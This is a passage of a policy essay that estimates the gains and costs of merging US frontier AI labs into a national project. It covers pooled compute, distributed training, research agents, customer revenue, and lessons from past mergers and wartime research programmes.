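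Researchers spread methods quickly when they change labs. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent several years in technical work at such a lab, notes that California has no non-compete agreements, so researchers can move at will. But they cannot take everything with them. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each, yet by jhallard's account it had not regained a place among the leading American labs. Labs may therefore know many of the same ideas but differ in how well they can carry them out, and a merger can pool that skill only if whole teams join.

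The labs also seem to have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI had problems with pre-training, and its progress came from post-training, the stage that refines a pre-trained model. A merger in that period could have combined OpenAI's post-training with a rival's newer base model.

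The leader's gain also depends on which lab is leading. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, took the top spot the following March. A merger built around Google just before OpenAI's release might have gained a factor of ten from this method, while one built around OpenAI would have gained nothing from it.

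The opening estimate of 1.3 to 1.5 comes from the four-month column. It starts with private improvements worth 1.4 to 1.8 at each rival, and assumes that the leader has already found half of these, that four rivals together offer twice as much new material as one, and that combined improvements deliver two-thirds of their expected gain. With the full range of yearly rates from Ho and colleagues, the same calculation gives anything from no gain to 2.4. The assumptions about overlap are guesses, and no published measurement exists to replace them.

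### Researchers and duplicated work

The labs do not publish comparable counts of their research staff, and nobody has measured how many researchers repeat a rival's work. As an invented example, suppose that five labs have 1,000 researchers each, and that 400 people at each lab do work that all five labs need, such as writing training software and cleaning data. A merged project needs 400 people for this instead of 2,000, which frees 1,600 for new work. The country's research staff, not counting duplicates, rises about 1.5-fold, from 3,400 to 5,000, while the leading lab's staff rises fivefold, from 1,000 to 5,000.

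Research would not speed up by the same amount, partly because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace (the parallelisation penalty) and partly because researchers differ so much. According to jhallard, what a few specific people know can decide whether a lab is at the frontier or only average, and a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. If pay reflects how much researchers contribute, freeing the 1,600 people from duplicated work would matter less than getting each lab's few best specialists to work together, assuming those specialists stayed.

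Some duplicated work is also useful as a check. In jhallard's experience, labs often get an excellent result from an experiment without knowing why. A second lab that tries the same idea with different software and data can show whether the result was luck. A merged project would have to repeat some experiments on purpose to get the same check.

### When the chips do the research

An AI research agent is a model that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results with little supervision. A lab with more chips can run more copies of it, so pooling chips also pools research labour that, unlike human researchers, cannot resign.

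Let *a* be the share of the leader's research that agents do, and *m* the compute multiplier. Suppose that the leader keeps its own staff, hires none of its rivals' researchers, and uses the same fraction of its chips for agents as before. Its research labour then grows by a factor of

$$(1-a) + a\,m.$$

With a compute multiplier of 3.5, the factor is 1.25 if agents do a tenth of the research, 2.25 if they do half, and 3.25 if they do nine-tenths. As agents do more of the research, it matters less whether the rivals' staff agree to join. The formula assumes that an agent can do the same work as a person. If people still have to choose the experiments and check the results, they will become a bottleneck and the gain will be smaller.

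There is some evidence that agents are already making programmers more productive. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This does not measure *a*, since people directed much of that work, but it is relevant because software development is most of what staff at frontier labs do, according to jhallard.

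A merger would also give everyone access to the best agent. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's staff used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. A merger would restore their access.

However, more copies of one model do not add variety, because they have the same training and are likely to suggest similar ideas. Researchers from five labs have worked on different systems and may disagree about what to try next.

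### The case for several bets

A simple model gives a sense of how much a country might lose by replacing rival teams, each with its own approach, with a single one. Suppose that a typical team makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient in a year, and that two-thirds of teams end up between 1.8 and 4.9. (Formally, the logarithm of the gain has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.) If *n* teams work independently, the best of them typically achieves

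$$3 \times e^{0.5\,d_n},$$

where *d*ₙ is the expected value of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one team, 0.56 for two and 1.16 for five. The best of two teams therefore typically achieves 4.0, and the best of five 5.4. Replacing five teams with one would cost a factor of 1.8 in the first year, which is more than the estimated gain from pooling methods.

Real labs are less independent than this, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the best of five typically achieves 4.0 rather than 5.4, and the loss falls to a factor of 1.3. The more alike the labs' methods and plans are, the less a merger gains by pooling them and the less it loses by ending the competition.

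In jhallard's view, luck plays a "depressingly large" part in any lab's success, and early choices have lasting effects. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning still helps its models on mathematics and science benchmarks. The choice between dense models, which use the whole network for every input, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only parts of it, can determine what hardware a lab builds and what it can try a year later. Management is also a bet, because the leading lab is probably ahead partly because it is well run, and a merged project with new managers might not be.

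The usual reply is that one project can run rival teams internally. It could give five teams a fifth of the chips each, compare their results after a few months, and then move most of the chips to the team with the best method. The project would still try five approaches, and the best one would get far more compute than any separate lab has. A large project could also test more ideas at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may look useless, or even harmful, in small experiments and help only in large ones.

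This arrangement delays much of the benefit of pooling. On the figures for the end of 2025, each of the five teams would have only 0.7 times as much compute as OpenAI had alone, until the project chose a winner. Teams under one director are also less independent than companies. Senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. In a national project, they would have had to ask for chips from the managers they disagreed with.

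## How much of the pooled hardware could one project use?

Within about a year, a merged project could probably use half the pooled chips for AI development, while the other half kept serving customers. The leading lab also uses about half its own chips for customers, so the merger could still multiply its development compute by about 3.5. That figure holds only for work that splits into many separate experiments. A single large training run would gain almost nothing at first and perhaps a factor of two later, because it needs similar chips with very fast links between them.

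### Chips that need different software

The five labs use different mixes of chips. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia GPUs, according to Epoch AI, while about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Trainium2, Amazon's own chip, and the rest was a mix of Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. TPUs provided three-quarters of Google's computing power, and AMD chips provided a fifth of Meta's. If DeepMind has the same mix as Google as a whole, and Anthropic's other half is split evenly between Nvidia and TPUs, the labs' combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents are almost two-thirds Nvidia and a quarter TPUs, with Trainium and AMD making up the rest.

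A lab cannot simply move its training system from one type of chip to another. Researchers write the model in a general framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, and that part moves fairly easily. But engineers would have to rewrite the kernels, small programs for the heaviest arithmetic that are tuned by hand for a particular chip. They would also have to divide the model among the chips differently, because memory and wiring vary. Then they would have to check that training on the new chips gives the same result, since small differences in rounding can build up over a long run. Labs have published little about how long this takes, so an estimate of several months is a guess.

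Anthropic already uses all three main types of chip, so a merged project would inherit Anthropic's working software for each. But if the project chose OpenAI's models, engineers would still have to adapt them to TPUs and Trainium. The project could instead leave each lab's software on its own chips and share only the ideas. DeepMind's staff could test an OpenAI method on TPUs by writing it into DeepMind's code, which takes much less work than moving the whole system.

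Using different chips in the same run is harder. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once, with the slowest group of chips at least 18% behind the fastest. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the faster groups waited only briefly for the slower ones before going ahead, this rose to 100% and the model scored about as well. Without that brief wait, the model's average score on image tests fell from 38 to 26. Both generations were Google's and ran the same software, so the experiment doesn't show that a run could combine TPUs with Nvidia chips.

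Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by their rated peak speed, so two labs with equal totals can get quite different amounts of work out of their chips, depending on how well their software suits the hardware.

### One training run across many sites

In a conventional training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process part of the same batch of text. They then average their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, and all apply the same update before starting the next batch. This method, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls data parallelism, is the easiest way to divide a run among distant sites. Other methods split a single copy of the model across chips and need much faster links. In Microsoft's newest data centres, the links between the 72 GPUs in each rack carry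 1.8 terabytes a second, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The links between racks carry 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second, an eighteenth as much.

With data parallelism, the time needed for each exchange is roughly

$$\text{signal delay} + \frac{\text{size of the gradients}}{\text{bandwidth}}.$$

At two bytes per weight, the gradients of a model with 2 trillion weights come to 32 terabits. Exchanging them between sites over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes more than five minutes. Processing a batch might take five seconds, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time. A link of 400 terabits a second would cut the exchange to less than a tenth of a second.

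Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much larger case, a model of 72 trillion weights trained at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that distance. With links of 6,000 terabits a second, the whole exchange between sites takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the five seconds needed for each batch. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres, not counting their chips.

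Distance is therefore mostly a planning and construction problem. The estimate is for sites built with the network in mind, but a merged project would start with sites that five labs and their cloud suppliers had chosen separately. Unused fibre could help, but crossing several states means getting several sets of permits. Microsoft laid 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year, so a government-backed project could probably connect its largest sites in months, or perhaps a year.

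Labs have already trained large models at more than one site. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a model of 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has since connected its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and a manager in its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the network as running a single training job across sites. In each case the sites belonged to one company or were planned to work together, which would not be true of a newly merged project.

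### Training with less communication

Sites can also exchange information less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining them every 100 steps instead of after each one reduces the data sent to about a hundredth. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that such methods have cut communication by a factor of up to 500 for models with up to 10 billion weights.

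Google DeepMind has since trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, while conventional training needed 198. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

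These models are tiny compared with frontier models. Twelve billion weights is less than a hundredth of the 2 trillion in the example above. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but the largest models they compared had 9 billion weights. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) warns that reducing communication makes the separate copies combine somewhat less well.

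The method might also help with breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in a tightly synchronised run any failure can stop the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training at this failure rate. Going from 600,000 chips to 1.2 million lowered the share of useful time from 69% to 58%, even when the system could drop broken groups and carry on. Doubling the chips therefore gave only 1.7 times as much useful work. With the chips in eight loosely connected groups, doubling them gave almost 1.9 times as much. The failure rate is deliberately harsh, but a merged project would have more chips than any of its members had, and so more breakdowns.

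### Work that can be spread out

Most AI development doesn't need one enormous training run. An experiment that fits on 5,000 chips can stay in one building, and a hundred such experiments can run in a hundred buildings with no fast links between them. Generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for later training) is also easy to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the model and send back the text.

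Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed, falls partway between the two. The attempts, called rollouts, can run anywhere, and only their text and scores have to be sent back. The sites also need fresh copies of the weights from time to time. For the model of 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, sending a copy takes less than three minutes at 100 gigabits a second. That is fast enough if the sites need one every hour, but the same link would be far too slow for an exchange every five seconds.

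Dean estimated how a leading lab divides its compute among these kinds of work. By his figures, pre-training took 24% of the total in 2024 and will take 1% by late 2027, while experiments, synthetic data and AI agents doing research rise from 25% to 63%. If he is right, pre-training, the work that suffers most from distance, will use almost none of the lab's compute by the time a merger is likely. But he assumes that the lab does no large pre-training run in 2027, and he calls this part of his forecast exploratory. A national project might well want such a run, since only a very large pool of chips makes it possible.

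### Customers, and the money they bring

Dean put external deployment, meaning inference for customers, at 33% of the leading lab's compute in 2024. He expected it to fall to 30% in 2025, 28% in 2026 and 13% by the last quarter of 2027, as the lab gave more chips to research and delayed releasing its best models. His forecast looks too low so far, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used half of its compute for customers in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. The company's spending on compute only doubled between the first and second quarters. Customers may therefore be using a larger share of its chips, although higher prices or more efficient models could also explain the difference.

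Serving customers reduces the fraction of the pool the project could use, but the multiplier falls below 3.5 only if the rivals use a larger share of their chips for customers than OpenAI does. If they used 70% and OpenAI used 50%, the project would have 2.5 times OpenAI's development compute.

Cutting off customers would double a project's development compute today. On Dean's figures, it would add only 15% by late 2027, and the leading company would lose about $140 billion a year in revenue, more than its $100 billion compute bill.

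Those revenues pay for the next chips. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $45 billion a year and spending about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year, on compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. A government would need around $74 billion a year to cover both companies' compute bills. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, $122 billion, would be enough, but more than half of it would replace private money rather than buy additional chips.

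Without that public money, a lab would lose more than it gained by cutting customers off. Suppose a lab doubles its development compute this way but can't buy any more chips. A similar lab that keeps its customers and quadruples its compute every year catches up in six months. If the first lab can still double its chips every year, it stays ahead for one year.

The loss would take effect gradually. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build, so sites already funded would keep opening for a while. Rent on existing chips, however, would still be due throughout. Investors would probably also become more cautious. Epoch AI expects them to fund compute in stages and to look at product sales before paying for the next stage, and a project with no products would have no sales to show them.

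A project could also free up chips in less drastic ways. OpenAI has around a billion users, and the project could limit free accounts while keeping the businesses that pay most. It could also use the chips that serve customers at night, when demand falls. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested something similar by adding chips to a training run only part of the time. When the added chips temporarily quadrupled the total, the run finished in 62% of its original time, compared with 80% with conventional training. The model was small, but the result suggests that chips reserved for customers could still be useful for development.

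### Chips that the labs do not own

OpenAI and Anthropic together use 2.9 million of the pool's 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and they rent nearly all of them. Whether a merged project could take over a rental contract, or use the chips for another lab's models, depends on contract terms that are mostly private. OpenAI reportedly has long contracts, so it would probably not lose its chips right away. But compute was scarce in early 2026, and rental prices rose by about 30%, so a cloud company that disliked the new arrangement could find other customers when a contract ended.

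AI labs do not control some of the chips that run their models. Cloud companies sell access to Claude and to OpenAI's models through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that these services account for roughly a tenth of the compute attributed to Anthropic, and says a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's service since April 2026, so a merger would not give the project those chips or the income from them.

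DeepMind is part of Google, which owns the chips and decides how many DeepMind gets. On Epoch AI's central estimates, almost two-fifths of DeepMind's compute serves business customers through Google Cloud. A merger that took DeepMind out of Google would gain its researchers, but no chips unless Google agreed to supply them. The same is true of Meta's lab. Anthropic could bring chips of its own, because it planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

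### A worked example

Suppose the five labs merged at the end of 2025 around OpenAI's models and software, every owner and cloud company cooperated, and half of each lab's chips served customers. On its own, OpenAI would have had about 0.87 million H100-equivalents for development. The project would have 3.06 million, but it could not use all of them for every task.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | For one large training run | For separate experiments |
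|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's development chips (Nvidia) | 0.87 million | Usable at once | Usable at once |
| Other labs' Nvidia development chips | 1.07 million | Usable after months | Usable at once |
| TPU, Trainium and AMD development chips | 1.12 million | Not usable | Usable after months |
| Chips serving customers | 3.06 million | Not usable | Not usable |
| **Multiplier at once** | | **1.0** | **2.2** |
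| **Multiplier after months** | | **2.2** | **3.5** |
| Usable fraction of the whole pool after months | | 32% | 50% |

The multipliers compare the project's usable chips with OpenAI's 0.87 million. For experiments, the delay comes from moving OpenAI's software to other chips. If the teams from DeepMind and Anthropic stayed and tested ideas in their own software, the project could have the full 3.5 immediately, though some results might not carry over to OpenAI's models.

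The figures for a single run assume that OpenAI could already use all of its development chips together. That is generous, since the chips were in several companies' data centres. If OpenAI could connect only 300,000 of them, taking over one large site might help immediately. SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis had around 550,000 H100-equivalents between them. Anthropic's main campus in Indiana had about 470,000, but those were Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI would have needed months to adapt its software to run on them.

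After that, the 2.2 multiplier depends on new fibre and on limiting breakdowns. At the failure rates that Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated, the gain in useful work might be nearer 1.8. If loosely connected training works for models with trillions of weights, and engineers can make it work across different makers' chips, the TPUs and Trainium chips could join the same run and raise the multiplier towards 3.5.

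## What do past mergers and pooled research programmes show about the cost?

Merging the labs would probably set the project back by about six months, within a range of three to twelve, and lead 15% to 35% of its research staff to leave in the first year. These figures are judgements from analogies, because nobody has merged competing frontier labs. The closest case is Google's merger of two AI labs it already owned. The other cases, drug companies and wartime contractors, involved real rivals but not AI.

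### Google Brain and DeepMind

Until it merged them in April 2023, Google had two leading AI labs: Brain, in California, and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. They competed for attention and resources, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google has merged its DeepMind subsidiary with Google Research's Brain division*. DeepMind focused more on long-term research and Brain more on products. Jeff Dean, who oversaw Google's AI research, wrote a half-page memo arguing that the company was splitting both its ideas and its compute, as he recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has also given compute as a reason for the merger, saying that even Google didn't have enough for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

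On 20 April 2023, Google combined the labs as Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Dean moved out of management (Alba and Love, 2023). In a message to staff, Hassabis said the work needed more speed and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

The first joint model, Gemini 1.0, came out on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger. The two labs had started work on it before they merged. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, dates the start to early 2023, so the model took up to eleven months. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported in *Introducing Gemini* that the largest version of the model beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. The public could not use that version until February 2024.

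The merger accounts for at most part of that time, since either lab alone would also have needed many months to build a model of that size. Google kept releasing models in the meantime, including PaLM 2 three weeks after the merger. Nobody outside the company can tell whether two separate labs would have caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 sooner.

Google's merger was easier than a national one would be. Both labs already answered to the same chief executive and could use the same chips and internal software. Even so, Dean called the merger organisationally complicated, especially with large teams in time zones eight hours apart.

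The merged lab took 23 months to reach the top of Epoch AI's index, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Cai (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google's models briefly overtook competitors again that November, before Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. The next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, then missed three release deadlines, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab on an independent index.

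Many senior people also left. Of the four Gemini leaders who gave a joint interview around the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, three had left or were leaving by August. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, the same week that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Dean and Vinyals left in August to found a start-up with two other Google veterans, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that David Silver, a longtime DeepMind researcher, left in February. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control on the day Google announced Dean's departure, though a spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

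Not all of this should be counted as a cost of the merger, which was three years old by then. The employees Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get rich by joining a lab before it went public. They also described burnout, and one had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Three engineers blamed the late model on Google's failure to prioritise coding.

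Two of the lab's problems are connected to the merger. London staff still described work and authority steadily shifting towards California, though Google disputes this. And because the lab had only one Gemini project, a mistake about coding affected the whole lab, whereas two projects might have made different choices.

### AI company deals in 2025 and 2026

None of the AI company mergers of 2025 and 2026 joined two frontier labs. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but SpaceX had no competing lab. Two of xAI's twelve founders left within about ten days of the announcement. Four others had already left, so the merger may not have been the reason.

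Smaller deals show how easily a research team can break up. In July 2025, OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers as part of a $2.4 billion licensing deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Within a month, Cognition had laid off about 30 of Windsurf's staff and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. Shazeer had returned to Google through a similar deal in 2024, when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from his start-up, Character.AI, but he stayed less than two years.

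### Drug mergers and acquired start-ups

Drug companies provide better statistics because they merge often and their patents and research budgets are public. *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared companies involved in 65 European drug mergers with similar companies that had not merged. The merged companies' patenting and research spending fell substantially. Their rivals' patenting and research spending also fell, by more than 20% within four years, which suggests that weaker competition was part of the cause. A company that owns two competing drugs has less reason to improve either, because the improved drug would take sales from the other.

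In *Mergers and Innovation in Big Pharma*, Ornaghi (2009) studied 27 large mergers between 1988 and 2004 and also found that merged companies did worse than comparable ones. Companies with more similar research did not do better after merging, even though they should have had more duplicated work to eliminate. This is a warning for AI labs, whose research overlaps a great deal.

But companies often merge because they are already in trouble. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, estimated how likely each of 383 firms was to merge. Firms that were more likely to merge grew more slowly whether they merged or not. After allowing for this, large firms that merged changed their research spending about as much as similar firms that didn't. Together, the three studies make it plausible that output falls after a merger, but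 they don't establish how much of the fall the merger causes.

None of them followed individual researchers. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2018) comes closer, using US Census records that link workers to employers. It compares workers who joined a company because it bought their start-up with regular hires at the same kind of company. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Kim attributes the difference to acquired workers not having chosen their new employer. Those who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave, and many founded their own companies.

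If five labs with 1,000 researchers each merged, and the four rivals' staff left at the rate of acquired workers while the leader's left at the ordinary rate, the project would lose 1,320 of the rivals' 4,000 researchers and 120 of the leader's 1,000, or 29% of the total. Without a merger, the labs would lose 12%, mostly to one another. The comparison is imperfect because the start-ups Kim studied were much smaller than today's AI labs, but AI researchers are at least as free to quit.

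### When governments pooled rivals

The Manhattan Project divided its people among several competing ways to make material for a bomb, which Hewlett and Anderson (1962) describe in *The New World*, the official history. It built separate plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, two ways of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. Different companies ran them, but the project pooled money, priority for scarce materials, and overall direction.

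A third enrichment method, thermal diffusion, came from a small Navy programme that the project had largely ignored. In 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding that uranium to the other plants. By 1945, the three methods were working as stages of one process, which supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Army had the first test bomb less than three years after taking over the project. That speed was impressive, but it involved enormous duplication and depended partly on the Navy team, which had stayed outside the project.

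The US synthetic-rubber programme shared much more. After Japan's advance in Asia threatened the supply of natural rubber, four big tyre makers and Standard Oil of New Jersey agreed in December 1941 to share patents and technical information. The companies stayed separate, but they settled on a common recipe and operated plants that the government paid for. According to the American Chemical Society's *U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* (1998), output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. But German chemists had already invented this type of rubber, so the main problem was making it in huge quantities. AI labs would be pooling their methods while still looking for better ones.

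Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, tested whether competitors would share in peacetime. The government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members supplied a similar amount along with some of their engineers. The members kept their chip designs to themselves and were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so Sematech turned increasingly to helping their equipment suppliers. Three members left in the early 1990s.

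Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared research spending by members of the Sematech consortium with that of other American chipmakers, before and after the consortium began. They estimated that membership reduced the members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. If the members got the same results for less money, the saving came from ending duplicated work. But the study measured spending rather than discoveries, so it can't show whether the members also learned less.

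The British government went further in 1968, when it helped push the country's main computer makers into a single company, International Computers Limited (ICL). It wanted a national champion that could compete with IBM, and contributed £17 million in grants and share purchases. The merger combined the management, sales forces and research of the two largest groups, International Computers and Tabulators and the computer business of English Electric. ICL kept their machines separate because they could not run each other's software and customers depended on both. *ICL: A Business and Technical History* (Campbell-Kelly, 1989) describes how the company set out to replace both lines with a common design. ICL announced the new range in October 1974, six years after the merger. In 1981 it needed government loan guarantees to survive.

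A merged AI project could avoid some of ICL's trouble by keeping one lab's models and dropping the others. That is politically hard, since every lab's managers will have reasons to keep their own models. Dropping a model that millions of customers use would also be hard while the project still needs their money.

The two wartime programmes left much of the work with separate organisations and shared what was easy to transfer, such as patents, money or partly enriched uranium. ICL merged everything and took longest to produce anything new. These cases favour a national project that leaves the labs' teams where they are, at least for the first year, although four cases can't prove a rule and the two successes had wartime budgets.

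### The people an AI project could lose

Some researchers would refuse to work for the state. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the company to reconsider, and that some London staff launched a union drive. At least one safety researcher resigned over the deal. Far more people objected than left, but the deal only let the government use a finished model, a much smaller change than moving everyone into a government project.

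Other researchers would object to working for a former competitor. A merger built around OpenAI, for instance, would mean asking Anthropic's founders to return to the company they left. Money might not persuade such researchers, since, according to jhallard, a surprising fraction of the core researchers at frontier labs are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Security clearances would exclude people who want to stay. Ordinary US clearances are open only to citizens, and the limited access available to some foreigners doesn't extend to top-secret work. A top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in 2024. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many have since become American citizens, but family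 and financial ties abroad can still delay or prevent a clearance.

Requiring clearances only for certain work, such as handling model weights, would let the project keep more people, but it would split teams into those who can see the results and those who can't. In jhallard's thought experiment, where the government gradually takes control of a lab, clearances slow work by putting new barriers between colleagues. Labs also employ many people on visas, and doubts about their status could lead some to leave before anyone asked them to.

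When people leave, they take knowledge that nobody has written down. A training run may produce a strange error that one engineer has seen before and can fix in an hour. Her replacement may need a week, even with the same code. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Written instructions alone were not enough, and the laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. The AI labs' code and documents would probably transfer less of their skill than managers expect, especially if the people who wrote them had left.

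jhallard describes how a few departures can slow a whole organisation. Three or four important people leave within a month, and their managers have to reorganise the teams and find new owners for fragile systems. Those who stay may also work less hard, write more defensively and wait for approval, which is difficult for a government to notice. In the scenario, an altered model that the government demands takes twice as long as usual to produce. jhallard invented these numbers to illustrate the process.

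Small delays in decisions add up because research goes in cycles. Suppose a team's experiments take two weeks each. If its manager approves the next one in a day, the team can do 24 in a year. If approval takes a week because the project has to divide chips among five former companies, the team can do only 17, over a quarter fewer.

Incentives would change too. Researchers at private labs own shares that could make them rich, and managers know a competitor may overtake them within weeks. A national project would probably end the chance to get rich from shares and would certainly weaken the pressure from competitors. It would still have foreign competitors, so the pressure might fall somewhat less than at a drug company that has bought its main rival. But a Chinese lab several months behind puts less pressure on a team than an American one that may release a better model next week.

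### Urgency, pay and freedom

Supporters of a national project can answer that the Manhattan Project faced most of these problems and still recruited the people it needed. Scientists joined partly because they feared a German bomb and partly because the Army compromised. The Army had planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian. Oppenheimer also held open discussions among his scientists, although the Army preferred to keep each group ignorant of the others' work.

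The government could also make exceptions to its rules about foreigners when the goal mattered enough. In 1940, Army investigators recommended against employing Enrico Fermi, an Italian, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, on secret work. Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, yet that December he led the team that ran the first nuclear reactor.

Few scientists left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds during the war. The best-known case is Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. His reason shows how much the scientists' commitment depended on a common enemy. AI researchers disagree about whether China poses a comparable danger, and some consider a race to build superhuman AI more dangerous. A merger after an attack or a serious AI accident would probably keep more researchers than one in ordinary times.

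High pay might help, though *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) calls it misguided to believe that the public sector can attract and keep leading AI experts simply by paying more. A project that worked through private contractors could at least pay more than civil-service salaries. Google offered some DeepMind staff large retention bonuses, but employees told Nolan that the money wasn't enough to make up for burnout.

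A national merger would have one advantage over Google's, because the labs that departing researchers usually join would be part of the project. Shazeer and Jumper could leave Google for other frontier labs, while someone leaving a national project would have to go abroad, join a much smaller company or stop doing frontier research. That would keep some people in their jobs, but they might not work as hard as before.

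Automating research would also reduce the damage. jhallard thinks a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break under government pressure, while one run by 15 executives with automated research would be much easier to control. Governments might therefore lose less by waiting for automation. Nobody knows how soon a lab could do without its best researchers, and they may be the last people whose work AI can replace.

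### An estimate of the loss

The cost of the transition depends on how far research slows down and for how long:

$$\text{months lost} = \text{length of transition} \times (1 - \text{pace during it}).$$

Pace here means research speed relative to the leading lab's before the merger, excluding the benefit of the extra chips. If research runs at half that speed for a year, the project loses six months.

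| Type of merger | Pace during transition | Length | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams stay in place and share chips and results | 75% | 12 months | 3 |
| One management, with mostly willing staff | 50% | 12 months | 6 |
| Forced merger, with clearances for most staff | 50% | 24 months | 12 |

The paces and lengths are guesses. Google's experience supports the lower half of the range, since its labs would have lost just under four months if they had worked at half speed between the merger and the first Gemini. ICL's six years suggest that a badly managed merger could lose more than twelve months, although designing a family of computers in the 1970s took longer than training a model does today. The drug studies also leave open the possibility of a large loss, because a fifth less research for four years would equal nearly ten months of lost work.

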